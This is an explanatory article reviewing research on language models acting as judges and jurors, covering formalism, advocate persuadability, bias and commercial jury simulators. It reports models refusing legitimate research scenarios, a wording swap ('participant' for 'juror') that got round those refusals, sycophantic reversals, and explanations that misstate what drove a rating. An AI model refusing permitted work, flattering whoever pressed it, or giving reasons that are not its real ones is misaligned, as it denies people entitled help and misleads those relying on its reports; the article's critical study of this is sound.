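The study also calls the models more accurate because their sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But a model can be closer to the average without agreeing with most judges. Suppose three judges give 3, 5 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and their sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that always gives 8 years differs from it by only 2, although two of the three judges would find 8 years much too harsh. The average would also include any prejudice the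 judges share.

### From following the law to being fair

These results support an argument for model judges that runs as follows.

1. A fair judge applies the law and ignores whatever the law makes irrelevant.
2. Human judges often fail to do this, and they differ from one another.
3. Model judges apply the law, ignore irrelevant facts and give consistent answers.
4. A party would therefore get a fairer decision from a model.

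The hope behind the argument is much older than computers. Surden (2024), in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, traces it to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and later *legal formalists*, who wanted law precise enough to leave judges little room for personal views. In the strongest version of this idea, a machine could apply the law.

The argument for model judges holds if models are better than the available people, even if they are imperfect. It is most attractive for unpopular defendants, who lose most when judges follow their sympathies. Researchers can also test a model more than any human judge would accept, using thousands of test cases before anyone relies on it.

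The weakest point is the assumption that the law determines the answer. It did in the accident case, at least under Wyoming's rule. But Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent in the war-crimes case as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been reading the law correctly.

Many appeals have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals in which at least one of the human judges had dissented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one side in 13 of the appeals, but that side had won in only six of the 13. Competent judges disagreed about what the law was in these cases, so a model's choice between the sides can't be described as following the law.

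The argument also generalizes from sympathy to every irrelevant influence. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments varied ethnicity, sex or wealth separately, so if the sympathetic and unsympathetic portraits differed in such traits, the design could not separate the effects of those traits from the effect of sympathy. A model that ignores an appeal to pity may still react to a defendant's ethnicity or dialect, as earlier models did in the sentencing and dialect experiments. Pity is perhaps the easiest influence to resist, because the file presents it openly and a model can name it and set it aside, as GPT-4o did in its written reasons. Influences that never appear in the written reasons are harder to detect.

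In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. He added that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, which can differ from how judges actually decide. If so, a model might be formalist because the opinions it learned from are written that way.

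### When a judge departs from the rule

Posner and Saran do not themselves accept the argument for model judges. In their 2025 paper, quoted by Norton and Rapoport in *Cyber-U*, they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

In an invented example, a statute gives injured passengers two years to sue, and one passenger files a day late because she was in a coma. If the statute lets courts extend the deadline for good reason, a judge who extends it is applying the law, and a judge who rejects the claim without considering an extension is making a mistake. If the statute allows no extension, a judge who hears the claim anyway is making an exception. That may be humane, but judges may make exceptions mainly for people they like.

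*Silicon Formalism* makes a similar concession about its own measure, which counts every departure from the law as an error. Posner and Saran note that under a flexible standard, a judge may simply be using the freedom it allows. They leave open whether error-free formalism makes a model better or worse than a human judge.

This defence fits the accident case better than the war-crimes case. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, although judges who reverted to the older rule may have been following habit rather than using their discretion. In the war-crimes case, sympathy helped some defendants and not others whose legal position was identical. Anyone defending that as justified discretion would have to show that the likeable defendant deserved a different answer to the same legal question.

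In another argument quoted by Norton and Rapoport, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals, because it decided much as students did and few people think students are better judges. This does not follow, because professional judges could be better than students at most of the job but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

Not all judges regard bending the rules as part of their work. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, says she has some limited power to "do equity". But if the law compels a result that would set a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it", and perhaps urge the higher court to reconsider.

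Human judges can weigh legal rules against justice, but Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models mostly did not. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

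The models' formalism therefore depends partly on the instructions. Katz and Zamir reduced it somewhat by asking models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, although the same kinds of prompt had failed in Posner and Saran's experiment. The models were still far more rigid than people. Katz's research summary, *AI and the Law*, describes the same rigidity in contract disputes. When the other side faced real hardship, some people waived their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as the right answer.

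Other studies find more flexibility. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) concludes that models can pick up on features of a case that people intuitively find relevant to whether someone broke a rule, which sceptics had thought machines could not do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers varied less and were generally close to people's, but some differed sharply from them. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons.

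The newest results suggest that formalism is not a fixed trait of language models. *JusticeAxis* (2026) checks whether a model's judgment is closest to the correct outcome, to one that applies a rule too rigidly, or to one that uses discretion without a legal basis. The paper's percentages imply that it tested 128 cases.

| Model | Closest to correct | Closest to too rigid | Closest to discretion without legal basis |
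|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The three open-weight models erred more often through unfounded discretion than through rigidity. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly leaned towards rigidity, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made too few errors to show a pattern. A legal search tool, apparently run on Qwen3.8-27B, cut that model's unfounded judgments from 30% to 2% but raised its rigid ones from 15% to 18%. Better access to the law may therefore reduce one kind of error while slightly increasing the other, though in this case the benefit far outweighed the harm.

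### Victims, employers and expert witnesses

Sympathy can favor victims as well as defendants. The *virtuous victim effect* is people's tendency to see someone who has been wronged as more moral than an otherwise identical person who has not. In court, it could make a judge too ready to believe a victim's testimony. The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence judgments about unrelated matters.

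Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested both effects in five models. Liu rewrote scenarios from earlier research to keep the models from recalling the published results, and changed one detail at a time. Each model answered each version ten times, in separate chats. The human figures come from the earlier studies.

| Effect | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT 5 Instant | ChatGPT 5 Thinking |
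|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in a woman's moral rating after a classmate breaks her iPad (9-point scale) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Award against a prestigious company, as a multiple of the award against an ordinary one | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Extra months in prison for a doctor who embezzles, compared with a receptionist | 8 | no answer | 13 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Rise in the death-sentence rating when an expert is from Ohio State, not Yale (10-point scale) | 1.5 | no answer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

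Most of the models favoured the victim more than people did and were less influenced by prestige. They also differed a great deal from one another. DeepSeek gave the doctor an extra year, while Gemini gave the doctor slightly less than the receptionist. The average of the five models is therefore a poor guide to how the one a court uses would behave.

With ten answers per version, a single run can produce much of an effect. One of Gemini's awards was $325 million. Its ten awards against the ordinary company totaled $243 million, an average of $24.3 million, so the $325 million award must have been against the prestigious one. Without it, Gemini's average award against the prestigious company falls from $74.5 million to about $47 million, and the ratio between the two averages falls from 3.1 to 1.9, close to that of most other models. These calculations assume that all ten runs produced a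 usable figure. The death-sentence ratings ranged from 3 to 9 within models, so average differences of 0.1 to 0.6 may be noise.

Some of the details Liu varied may be relevant. A doctor who steals from patients betrays a closer trust than a receptionist does, and a court might reasonably punish the doctor more harshly. Prestigious companies tend to pay more, so their employees may lose more money through discrimination. The direction of the Yale result is also hard to interpret. The expert testifies that the defendant is mentally fit for trial, which helps the prosecution, so a more respected expert should make a death sentence more likely. Liu expected the reverse, reasoning that a convincing expert would lead the court to consider an insanity verdict.

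Liu also tested a prejudice about sexual assault. People tend to give a victim less moral credit if she had at first consented to intimacy, even though the assault is just as wrong. In the human study, this reduced the rise in her moral rating from 1.1 points to 0.2. Liu reports that no model showed this penalty. However, only the two versions of ChatGPT rated both kinds of victim, and they gave every victim 9.0, the top of the scale, so a small difference could not show up. The other models refused one or both scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 also refused to decide the embezzlement and death-penalty cases. Refusing to hear some kinds of case would be another form of unfairness in a model judge.

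### Measuring the advantage of a better advocate

A hearing is pointless unless the judge is open to persuasion, but a judge who sides with the better lawyer whatever the merits has not really decided the case. Chen and colleagues gave a single example, a shipping dispute in which one trained lawyer agent won whichever side it argued. Suttle and Lillis measured how often this happens.

The study used five split appeals each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. An OpenAI model summarised the facts and the central legal question. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. For each trial, a program picked a case at random, drew the two sides' arguments from different advocates, and sent the same prompt to all the judges in turn. There were 20 judge set-ups, some of which used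 the same model at different reasoning levels, and 24,000 trials in total.

The random draw of sides separates the quality of the advocate from the merits of the case. If a judge always favours the tenant in a particular dispute, GPT-5.1 and its opponent each win about half the time, because each represents the tenant in about half the trials. If GPT-5.1 instead wins 70 trials out of 100, something in the arguments must have made the difference, since a run of easy cases is an unlikely explanation when its opponent had the easy side just as often.

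For each pair of advocates, A and B, Suttle and Lillis calculate

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials and B wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the win rate of the advocate who wins more often, here 75%.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, though the highest score in the paper's table works out at 70%. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%.

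The lower averages include some luck, because the formula counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger. Each judge decided about 100 trials per pair of advocates in each of the experiment's two conditions. If a judge had decided at random, a typical split would have been 54 to 46, giving the "stronger" advocate a 54% success rate. The lowest average, 58%, is therefore only a modest effect, though chance cannot explain a figure of 90%.

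### Firm judges and confused ones

A low score can mean that a judge sticks to its own view of the case, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and picks a winner almost at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these possibilities. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had each model decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite side.

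| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order is reversed | Result changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |

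The second and third columns show that GPT-5-nano was mostly confused, although the first column makes it look like the least persuadable judge. It changed its decision more often than random guessing would when the arguments swapped places, and almost any one-sided argument could change its decision. Gemini has a similar score in the first column, but it rarely changed its decision in either test. A court that chose its model by the first column alone could end up with the worst judge in the experiment.

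Some of the changes after reversing the order may be ordinary randomness. Suttle and Lillis compare them with how often each model gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments, which for Gemini was 92% of the time. But either run in a pair can produce an unusual answer, so two Gemini runs could differ up to 15% of the time by chance. The 11% rate of change after reversing the order therefore need not be an effect of order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation allows at most 6%, well below the 18% observed.

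In a second version of the one-sided test, the conversation included the model's own earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time, up from 11% without it. Suttle and Lillis connect this with *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the user. The trial format largely removes the problem because two advocates argue opposite sides, leaving no single user to please. The problem would return if an official privately argued with a model about its draft decision.

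### What persuades a model judge

A hearing is meant to let good legal points persuade the judge. If polished wording persuades the judge, parties who can afford it have an advantage. Suttle and Lillis found signs that legal content matters, but could not say how much.

Each of two advocate models argued against a copy of itself, with one copy seeing a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one result was statistically significant by itself. In that match-up, the informed copy of GPT-4o won 68% of trials judged by DeepSeek-chat. Most of the judges were also harder to persuade in Irish cases than in American ones. Models probably know less about Irish law, so they may be worse at recognising a strong argument about it, whereas polished wording should be equally persuasive in both.

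Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, which is consistent with the view that models are formalists. However, advocates may argue from a law's purpose when its wording is against them, in which case their weak position would explain why they lost.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o's last, although the model judges consistently found them the least persuasive. The model judges may respond to something that people don't notice or don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

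### Who benefits

When DeepSeek-chat judged the most unequal pairing of advocates, a party's chance of winning averaged about 90% with the stronger advocate and 10% with the weaker one. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, warns that such a judge gives a structural advantage to those who can pay for the best advocates, whether human or AI. A model with no prejudice against the poor could treat rich and poor parties identically in a counterfactual test and still favour the rich, because they arrive with better arguments. Cheap AI advocates might narrow the gap if both sides had equally good ones.

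These figures come from cases that divided senior judges, where persuasion can have the most effect. The merits should matter more in a case about a simple theft or an unpaid bill. The model judges also read two short arguments and a summary of the facts, and could not question either side.

Nobody knows how human judges would score on the same test. People pay for good lawyers partly because they expect them to win more often. If human judges sided with the stronger of these advocates 80% of the time, replacing the judges with Gemini 3 Pro would reduce the advantage of wealth, and replacing them with DeepSeek-chat would increase it. If the human figure were 55%, both models would increase it. Suttle and Lillis say that the models should be compared with senior lawyers and judges, not with paid survey participants. The sentencing study recruited 123 retired judges, so researchers should be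 able to give a similar group the same pairs of arguments.

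## Imitating human jurors and deciding fairly are different goals

A model juror that copies people's prejudices is a good simulation but would be a bad member of a jury. In Sun and colleagues' study, both the models and the human mock jurors were harsher on a White defendant. That match is useful to a lawyer who wants a realistic rehearsal, but a manuscript of the study, *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, gives it as a reason why models cannot yet serve as an unbiased replacement for people.

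### One acquittal, two readings

In October 2025, UNC School of Law staged a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The trial was based on a real North Carolina case in which a judge convicted a teenager of robbery and an appeal court upheld the conviction. The fictional defendant was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where 10% of the students were Black. The prosecution argued that he had helped the robbers by his presence and position. The defence replied that being there did not prove he shared their intent. All three models voted to acquit, although ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, according to the school's account in *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*.

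The models failed to predict what the court did, but they may have applied the standard of reasonable doubt better than the judge, who might have found a Black teenager more threatening than a White one. The trial can't show whether the models or the judge was right, because nobody has independent proof of what the real student intended. The comparison is also loose because the models read a transcript of law students acting out the case, while the judge heard the real witnesses. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the exercise, had defended the real student.

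Eisha Jain, another law professor on the panel, objected that real jurors bring life experience to a case. They can also refuse to convict even when the evidence supports guilt, which is called *jury nullification*. So people depart from the law out of mercy as well as prejudice. A faithful simulation would have to copy both kinds of departure, but the designer of a fair decision-maker would have to choose which to keep.

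### How JuryBench measures the effect of a statement

The largest experiment with model jurors is JuryBench, Wu's set of 500 invented American criminal cases. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who defies it. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write the cases and gave it examples of such pairs. In these examples, a poor Black woman of 37 becomes rich and educated, and a successful, grumpy white man who dismisses feminism becomes poor and empathetic. The evidence stays the same, but several traits and the defendant's statement to the jury change at once, so the pairs are less precise than a counterfactual test that changes a single fact.

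Twelve personas judge both defendants, with and without the statement, so each model makes 48 decisions per case and 24,000 across the 500 cases. Twenty models should have produced 480,000 decisions, but Wu reports 432,000, and the appendix doesn't explain the gap. Eighteen models would produce exactly 432,000, as would 20 models on 450 cases, so the figure may come from an earlier version of the study.

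Wu measures the effect of a statement on the 0–15 severity scale:

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

If a juror convicts the defendant of a severity-9 crime without the statement and a severity-6 crime with it, the effect is +3. A negative effect means the statement made the outcome worse for the defendant.

The statement left the severity unchanged in an average of 76% of decisions, ranging from 68% to 86% across models. For 15 of the 20 models, the average effect was negative. Some model jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others treated an emotional speech as a performance. The table compares some of the models with the 12 lay Americans who judged 25 of the cases.

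| Jurors | Average effect, 500 cases | Average effect, 25 cases | Severity unchanged, 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | −0.29 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | +0.50 | 78% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | −0.31 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | −0.28 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | −0.65 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | −0.87 | 76% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | −0.92 | 67% |

Kimi K2.5's results look remarkably human here, unlike Gemini 3 Flash's. But Grok's effect changed sign between the full set and the 25 cases, so the smaller set is a weak basis for deciding which model best imitates humans.

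Wu compares the unchanged decisions with research suggesting that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements, but the resemblance may be superficial. The 12 people gave a verdict, then read the statement and voted again, so they may have kept their first answer out of stubbornness or a wish to look consistent. Neither motive can explain the models' unchanged decisions, because a model received the two versions of a case in separate prompts and had no earlier verdict to stick to. Wu also doesn't report how often a model's verdict changed when the prompt stayed the same, so some of the changes may be noise.

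### Sympathy between juror and defendant

Wu's main finding concerns the match between a juror and a defendant. Each persona has an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Each defendant has an affinity score on the same scale, which predicts whether conservative or liberal jurors will feel more sympathy. *Background fit* is the product of the two:

background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's affinity

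A juror at +3 and a defendant at +4 have a fit of +12. If the juror is at −3 instead, the fit is −12. Two conservatives also have a positive fit, because their minus signs cancel out.

The product of the two scores is an imperfect measure of similarity. A juror and a defendant who both score +2 have a fit of only 4, while a juror at +5 and a defendant at +2 have a fit of 10. A juror at 0 has a fit of 0 with every defendant, including one who also scores 0.

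Wu then used a regression to see which features go with a helpful statement:

statement effect = α + β₁ × emotional appeal + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × background fit

A lawyer rated each statement's emotional appeal and remorse from 1 to 5. Wu rescaled all three factors to have the same average and spread so that their coefficients could be compared. If β₃ is positive, a statement helps more, or hurts less, when the juror and the defendant are on the same political side.

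Background fit had the most consistent effect of the three, with a statistically significant positive coefficient for a large majority of the models and a significant negative one for none. Emotional appeal and remorse helped with some models and hurt with others. Matching also mattered before the defendant spoke. In nearly all models, jurors on the stereotypical defendant's side were more lenient to that defendant than to the one who defied the stereotype, and jurors on the other side did the reverse.

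The regression in the appendix also includes combinations of the three factors. The coefficient for emotion, remorse and fit combined isn't statistically significant in any of the 20 models, although Wu concludes that the three reinforce one another. For GPT-4o Mini, the coefficients are +8.3 for fit and −7.9 for fit combined with emotion, even though statements changed its verdicts by only 0.2 points on average. Large coefficients that nearly cancel out usually mean that the factors overlap too much for a regression to separate them.

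Ideology also had a clear effect of its own, with conservative personas giving the harshest verdicts, followed by neutral and then liberal ones. In about 70% of the models, a statement changed the verdicts of conservative personas more than those of liberal personas.

A defence lawyer planning a trial can use these findings to anticipate which jurors will be hard to win over. But if a simulated jury decided a defendant's case, the verdict would depend on which personas the court had loaded.

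### How much of the result was in the prompts

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, defendants, statements and personas, as well as the affinity scores, which predicted who would sympathise with whom. Wu then found that language models, including GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of it, sympathised roughly as predicted. This may only show that language models share the same assumptions about people. Those assumptions could be correct, since the models learned them from human writing, but agreement among models is not independent evidence of that.

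The lawyer flagged 67 cases for rewriting, and an expert trained in sociology corrected 51 affinity scores. But both started from what GPT-5.4 had written, and judging that a score looks plausible doesn't measure how jurors behave.

The result on ideology is more obviously circular. Wu asked GPT-5.4 to include each persona's "likely jury perspective" in its description, and the liberal law firm assistant in Wu's example is "likely to emphasize defendant rights". The verdict prompt then tells the model that its background may affect its decision, so when this persona is lenient, the model is partly following instructions.

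The 12 personas are also spread over 11 possible ideology scores, so each score has only one or two personas. If the most conservative persona is also old, rural and religious, the experiment can't separate the effect of politics from that of age, place or religion. A better test would change only the politics in each biography and leave out any hint of how the juror is likely to vote.

Wu cites several studies in which conservative people were more likely to convict, so the models' lean is probably in the right direction. But Wu could not check the size of that lean against people with strong views, because nearly all of the 12 human participants were close to the political centre. For the same reason, Wu left background fit out of the human regression.

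Wu's second reason for leaving it out is more damaging. Wu writes that people who read about a defendant in a text survey easily overlook the person's background, whereas models process it as if they had a real person in front of them. If that is true, the models reacted more strongly to the written background than people did, so they failed to imitate people on the factor that Wu found most influential. The models might still resemble jurors who see the defendant in court, but JuryBench has no data on such jurors.

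### Twelve hundred people and a confession

Harrington and Stillwell (2026) used a much larger human benchmark in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*. They gave a short robbery case to about 1,200 American adults eligible for jury service. In the case, two men, George and William, are on trial together, and George has confessed to the police. Participants had to assume that George was telling the truth and consider only whether William was guilty.

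In such trials, the prosecution may want to use George's confession even though George won't testify, which means William's lawyer can't question him about it. Courts sometimes allow this if the confession doesn't name William. Each participant read one of four versions of George's statement. In three, he confessed that he had committed the robbery with "William", "the other person" or "[blank]". In the fourth, he made a remark that implicated William only when combined with William's own testimony. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the statement made them to find William guilty.

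Harrington and Stillwell then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 a persona matching each participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education, and asked for the same rating. The mean error below is the average distance between the persona's rating and the real person's. The signed error keeps the direction of the difference, so a negative figure means the model rated the confession as less incriminating than people did.

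| Model | Mean error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

People's own ratings were 2.03 points from the human average, and Harrington and Stillwell conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less precise than real jurors. But that figure doesn't measure how well one person's rating predicts another's, because two randomly chosen people typically differ from each other by more than each differs from the average. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the difference is about 1.4 times as large, or 2.9 points. By that standard, GPT-4.1 predicted a particular juror's rating better than another juror would have, Gemini did about as well as another juror, and Claude did worse.

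A program that ignored the persona and always answered with the human average would have had an error of 2.03, lower than any of the three models had. Someone would have to survey people first to know the average, but the result shows how little the personas contributed.

GPT-4.1's signed error of almost zero is an average over four versions of the confession, so opposite errors could have cancelled out. Claude's error did vary between versions. In the two versions that left out William's name, Claude's average rating was about 1.9, while people's was about 6.3. In the other two, Claude's average was about 5.4 and people's was about 5.9. So nearly all of Claude's lean came from how it judged whether "the other person" or a blank points to William. Claude explained that a statement that doesn't name William is no evidence against him. People apparently noticed that he was the only other person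 on trial.

Claude clearly failed to imitate jurors here, but whether it decided William's case well is harder to judge. A judge who admits such a confession would normally instruct the jury not to use it against William, and a juror who obeyed would give it no weight. Claude came closer to doing that than people did. But the researchers gave jurors no such instruction and told them to believe George. Given those facts, it is reasonable to infer that William was the accomplice, and Claude's refusal to do so looks like poor reasoning.

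The case also gives no race, age or background for George or William. The experiment can therefore show how well a model imitates different jurors, but not whether it copies their prejudices about defendants.

### Which jurors did the models imitate worst?

Leaving aside the smallest groups, Claude's error was largest for people with incomes below $25,000 (3.69), followed by Asian people (3.59). Gemini's error was largest for Hispanic people (3.28), and GPT-4.1's was largest for people with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000 (2.73).

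Harrington and Stillwell write that some models were consistently worse at imitating jurors who were poor, less educated or from ethnic minorities. Their tables support this only in part. Claude's error was smaller for Hispanic people (3.13) than for white people (3.37), and Gemini's was smaller for the poorest group (2.73) than for the richest (3.15). The groups are also small. Only 138 people had incomes below $25,000, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points, so even Claude's worst result might be partly due to chance. The evidence that the models imitated most people badly is much stronger than the evidence that they imitated some groups worse than others.

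A bigger problem with the claim that the models exaggerated differences between groups is that the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for Gemini. In one passage, its Republican personas gave an average rating of 6.82 and its Democratic personas 5.23, a gap four times as large as the one between real Republicans and Democrats. In another, the averages are 6.65 for Republicans and 6.82 for Democrats. Gemini's signed error, which is its average for a group minus the human average, was +0.63 for Republicans and +1.12 for Democrats. Gemini therefore overestimated Democrats' ratings by more than Republicans', which fits the second passage and rules out the first.

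The same check contradicts the article's reported average of 5.51 for Gemini's Black personas. Black participants averaged 6.25, and Gemini's signed error for them was +0.82, so the personas' average must have been about 7.07.

### Stereotypes and sameness

Stereotyping was easier to see in the early tests, when Harrington and Stillwell let the models invent the jurors. They asked for panels that resembled a real federal jury pool. One juror was 102 years old and worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the manager of a paper company in Scranton, who is the main character of the television comedy *The Office*. There were also far too many activists and artists. (Claude often refused the task altogether, but replacing "juror" with "participant" was the kind of small change that got round most refusals.)

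Census and employment data made the panels more plausible, but the researchers still noticed that a Latina nurse was more likely to worry about discrimination, while a white veteran tended to stress law and order. They observed this informally and did not measure it, but it suggests that a panel can have the right proportion of each group and still consist of stereotypes.

In the main experiment, the more visible problem was that the jurors' ratings were too similar. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 Black personas, all 33 with only a high school diploma, and all 103 with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000. Harrington and Stillwell infer that identity determined the rating. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave nearly everyone a 9, in which case many groups would be unanimous by chance and identity would have made hardly any difference.

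Claude did something similar when the confession omitted William's name. Six of its explanations mentioned the juror's education, in phrases such as "as someone with higher education", and the rating was 2 each time. But Claude also predicted a rating of about 2 for nearly all its other personas, whatever their education. Harrington and Stillwell point out that Claude used the juror's education to justify the rating, but the education did not determine it. A lawyer who read one of these explanations might believe that graduates would be especially sceptical of the confession, when Claude had predicted the same scepticism from nearly everyone.

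The lack of variation in Claude's ratings matters for predicting verdicts. The standard deviation of people's ratings was between 2.2 and 2.7 at each level of education, while Claude's was below 0.7. In an American criminal trial, one holdout can prevent a conviction, so a simulation in which all twelve jurors rate a confession 9 could predict the wrong verdict if one real juror would have rated it 2.

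Demographic personas may be the wrong tool. Real Democrats and Republicans differed by only about a third of a point in this experiment, and so did the poorest and richest participants. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore hardly change its answer when the persona's party or income changed. According to *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), jurors' pretrial attitudes reliably predict the direction of their verdicts, although few studies have built predictive models from them. Personas based on views about the police or confessions might work better than ones based on income and ethnicity. They would also give the model less reason to rely on group stereotypes.

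### Training a model on real jurors

Harrington and Stillwell also tried *fine-tuning* (further training on new examples) with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They paired each question with the average or most common human answer. The model's answers to several questions were then statistically consistent with the human ones. The researchers report an average error of 0.31 points, and say errors for certain demographic groups fell from 40% to less than 10% in some instances.

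The 0.31 figure can't be comparable with GPT-4.1's 2.52. People with the same demographic profile often gave very different ratings, so no model given only the profile could predict each person's rating to within a third of a point. The 0.31 probably measures the difference between the model's average rating and the human average.

The test was also too easy. Harrington and Stillwell had not set aside any of the human data for testing, and the model was tested on the same confession scenarios it had trained on. It could have done well by memorising four typical answers. They plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and keep some for a proper test. Even that test would not show whether the model could predict reactions to a new kind of evidence, such as a doubtful eyewitness.

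Better training data could also make a model less fair. Harrington and Stillwell suggest that a survey of residents of Norman, Oklahoma, could produce a model of local jurors. If people there distrusted a certain kind of defendant, a well-trained model would reproduce that distrust.

### Synthetic juries for sale

Lawyers can already buy simulated jurors. Legaltech Hub lists SyntheticJuror, founded in 2023, as a product for focus groups, mock trials and settlement talks. Pulse 2.0's *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding* describes a newer service that predicts how jurors and judges will receive an argument. *Designing Persuasion* (Yoon, 2026) depicts a trial team testing three opening statements on dozens of synthetic jurors overnight.

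The vendors' evidence is thin. In *The Future of Litigation Research*, Reeves and Yeykelis (2026) report a public contest in Nashville between a human mock jury and 100 simulated jurors. Yeykelis is the chief executive of Viewpoints.ai, the company behind the simulation. In the fictitious case, a woman sued a bar after she fell off its mechanical bull and a drunk customer later crashed into the vehicle she was riding in. The human jurors favoured the bar by 7 votes to 4, and the most common result among 10,000 simulated juries was 7 to 5 for the bar. Reeves and Yeykelis call the contest a tie, but the human jurors would have awarded the woman a little over $50,000 if forced to name a sum, while the simulation gave $200,000.

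The 7–5 split appeared in 23% of the simulated juries. Twelve jurors tossing coins would produce it 19% of the time. One case with a nearly even vote can't show that a simulation captures how jurors decide. A better demonstration would use many cases, including some with lopsided votes.

Reeves and Yeykelis explicitly aim to imitate human jurors. They advise users to make sure that simulated jurors have imperfect attention and memory, and that "cognitive and implicit biases" affect their decisions. They also recommend choosing models that reproduce human psychological biases accurately. Hu and colleagues test models for bias in the hope of reducing it, but a jury simulator is supposed to have the biases of human jurors.

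Independent evidence is less encouraging. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case?* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who tested commercially available AI mock jurors on two cases. The predictions differed widely from human decisions and from one another, even when they came from the same product.

The Holland & Hart article adds that a model can't predict how jurors will react to an ordinary case, because nobody has written about it online. The same objection applies to human consultants, who haven't seen the case before either and must also generalise from similar ones. Experiments are needed to test how well models do this. The article treats consultants' experience as the better guide, but *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* notes that almost no studies have compared algorithms with consultants who had the same information.

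### Who bears the cost of a bad imitation

An inaccurate synthetic jury can harm defendants and real jurors as well as the lawyer who paid for it.

Judges often have to estimate how a "reasonable juror" would respond to evidence, and Harrington and Stillwell hope that better simulations could one day help. Suppose a court had used Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether removing William's name from a confession protects him. The model's rating of 1.9 would have suggested that the confession did him little harm, but human readers rated it 6.3. The court might then admit a confession that real jurors would hold against him, and a scholar who relied on the same simulation might defend admitting such confessions.

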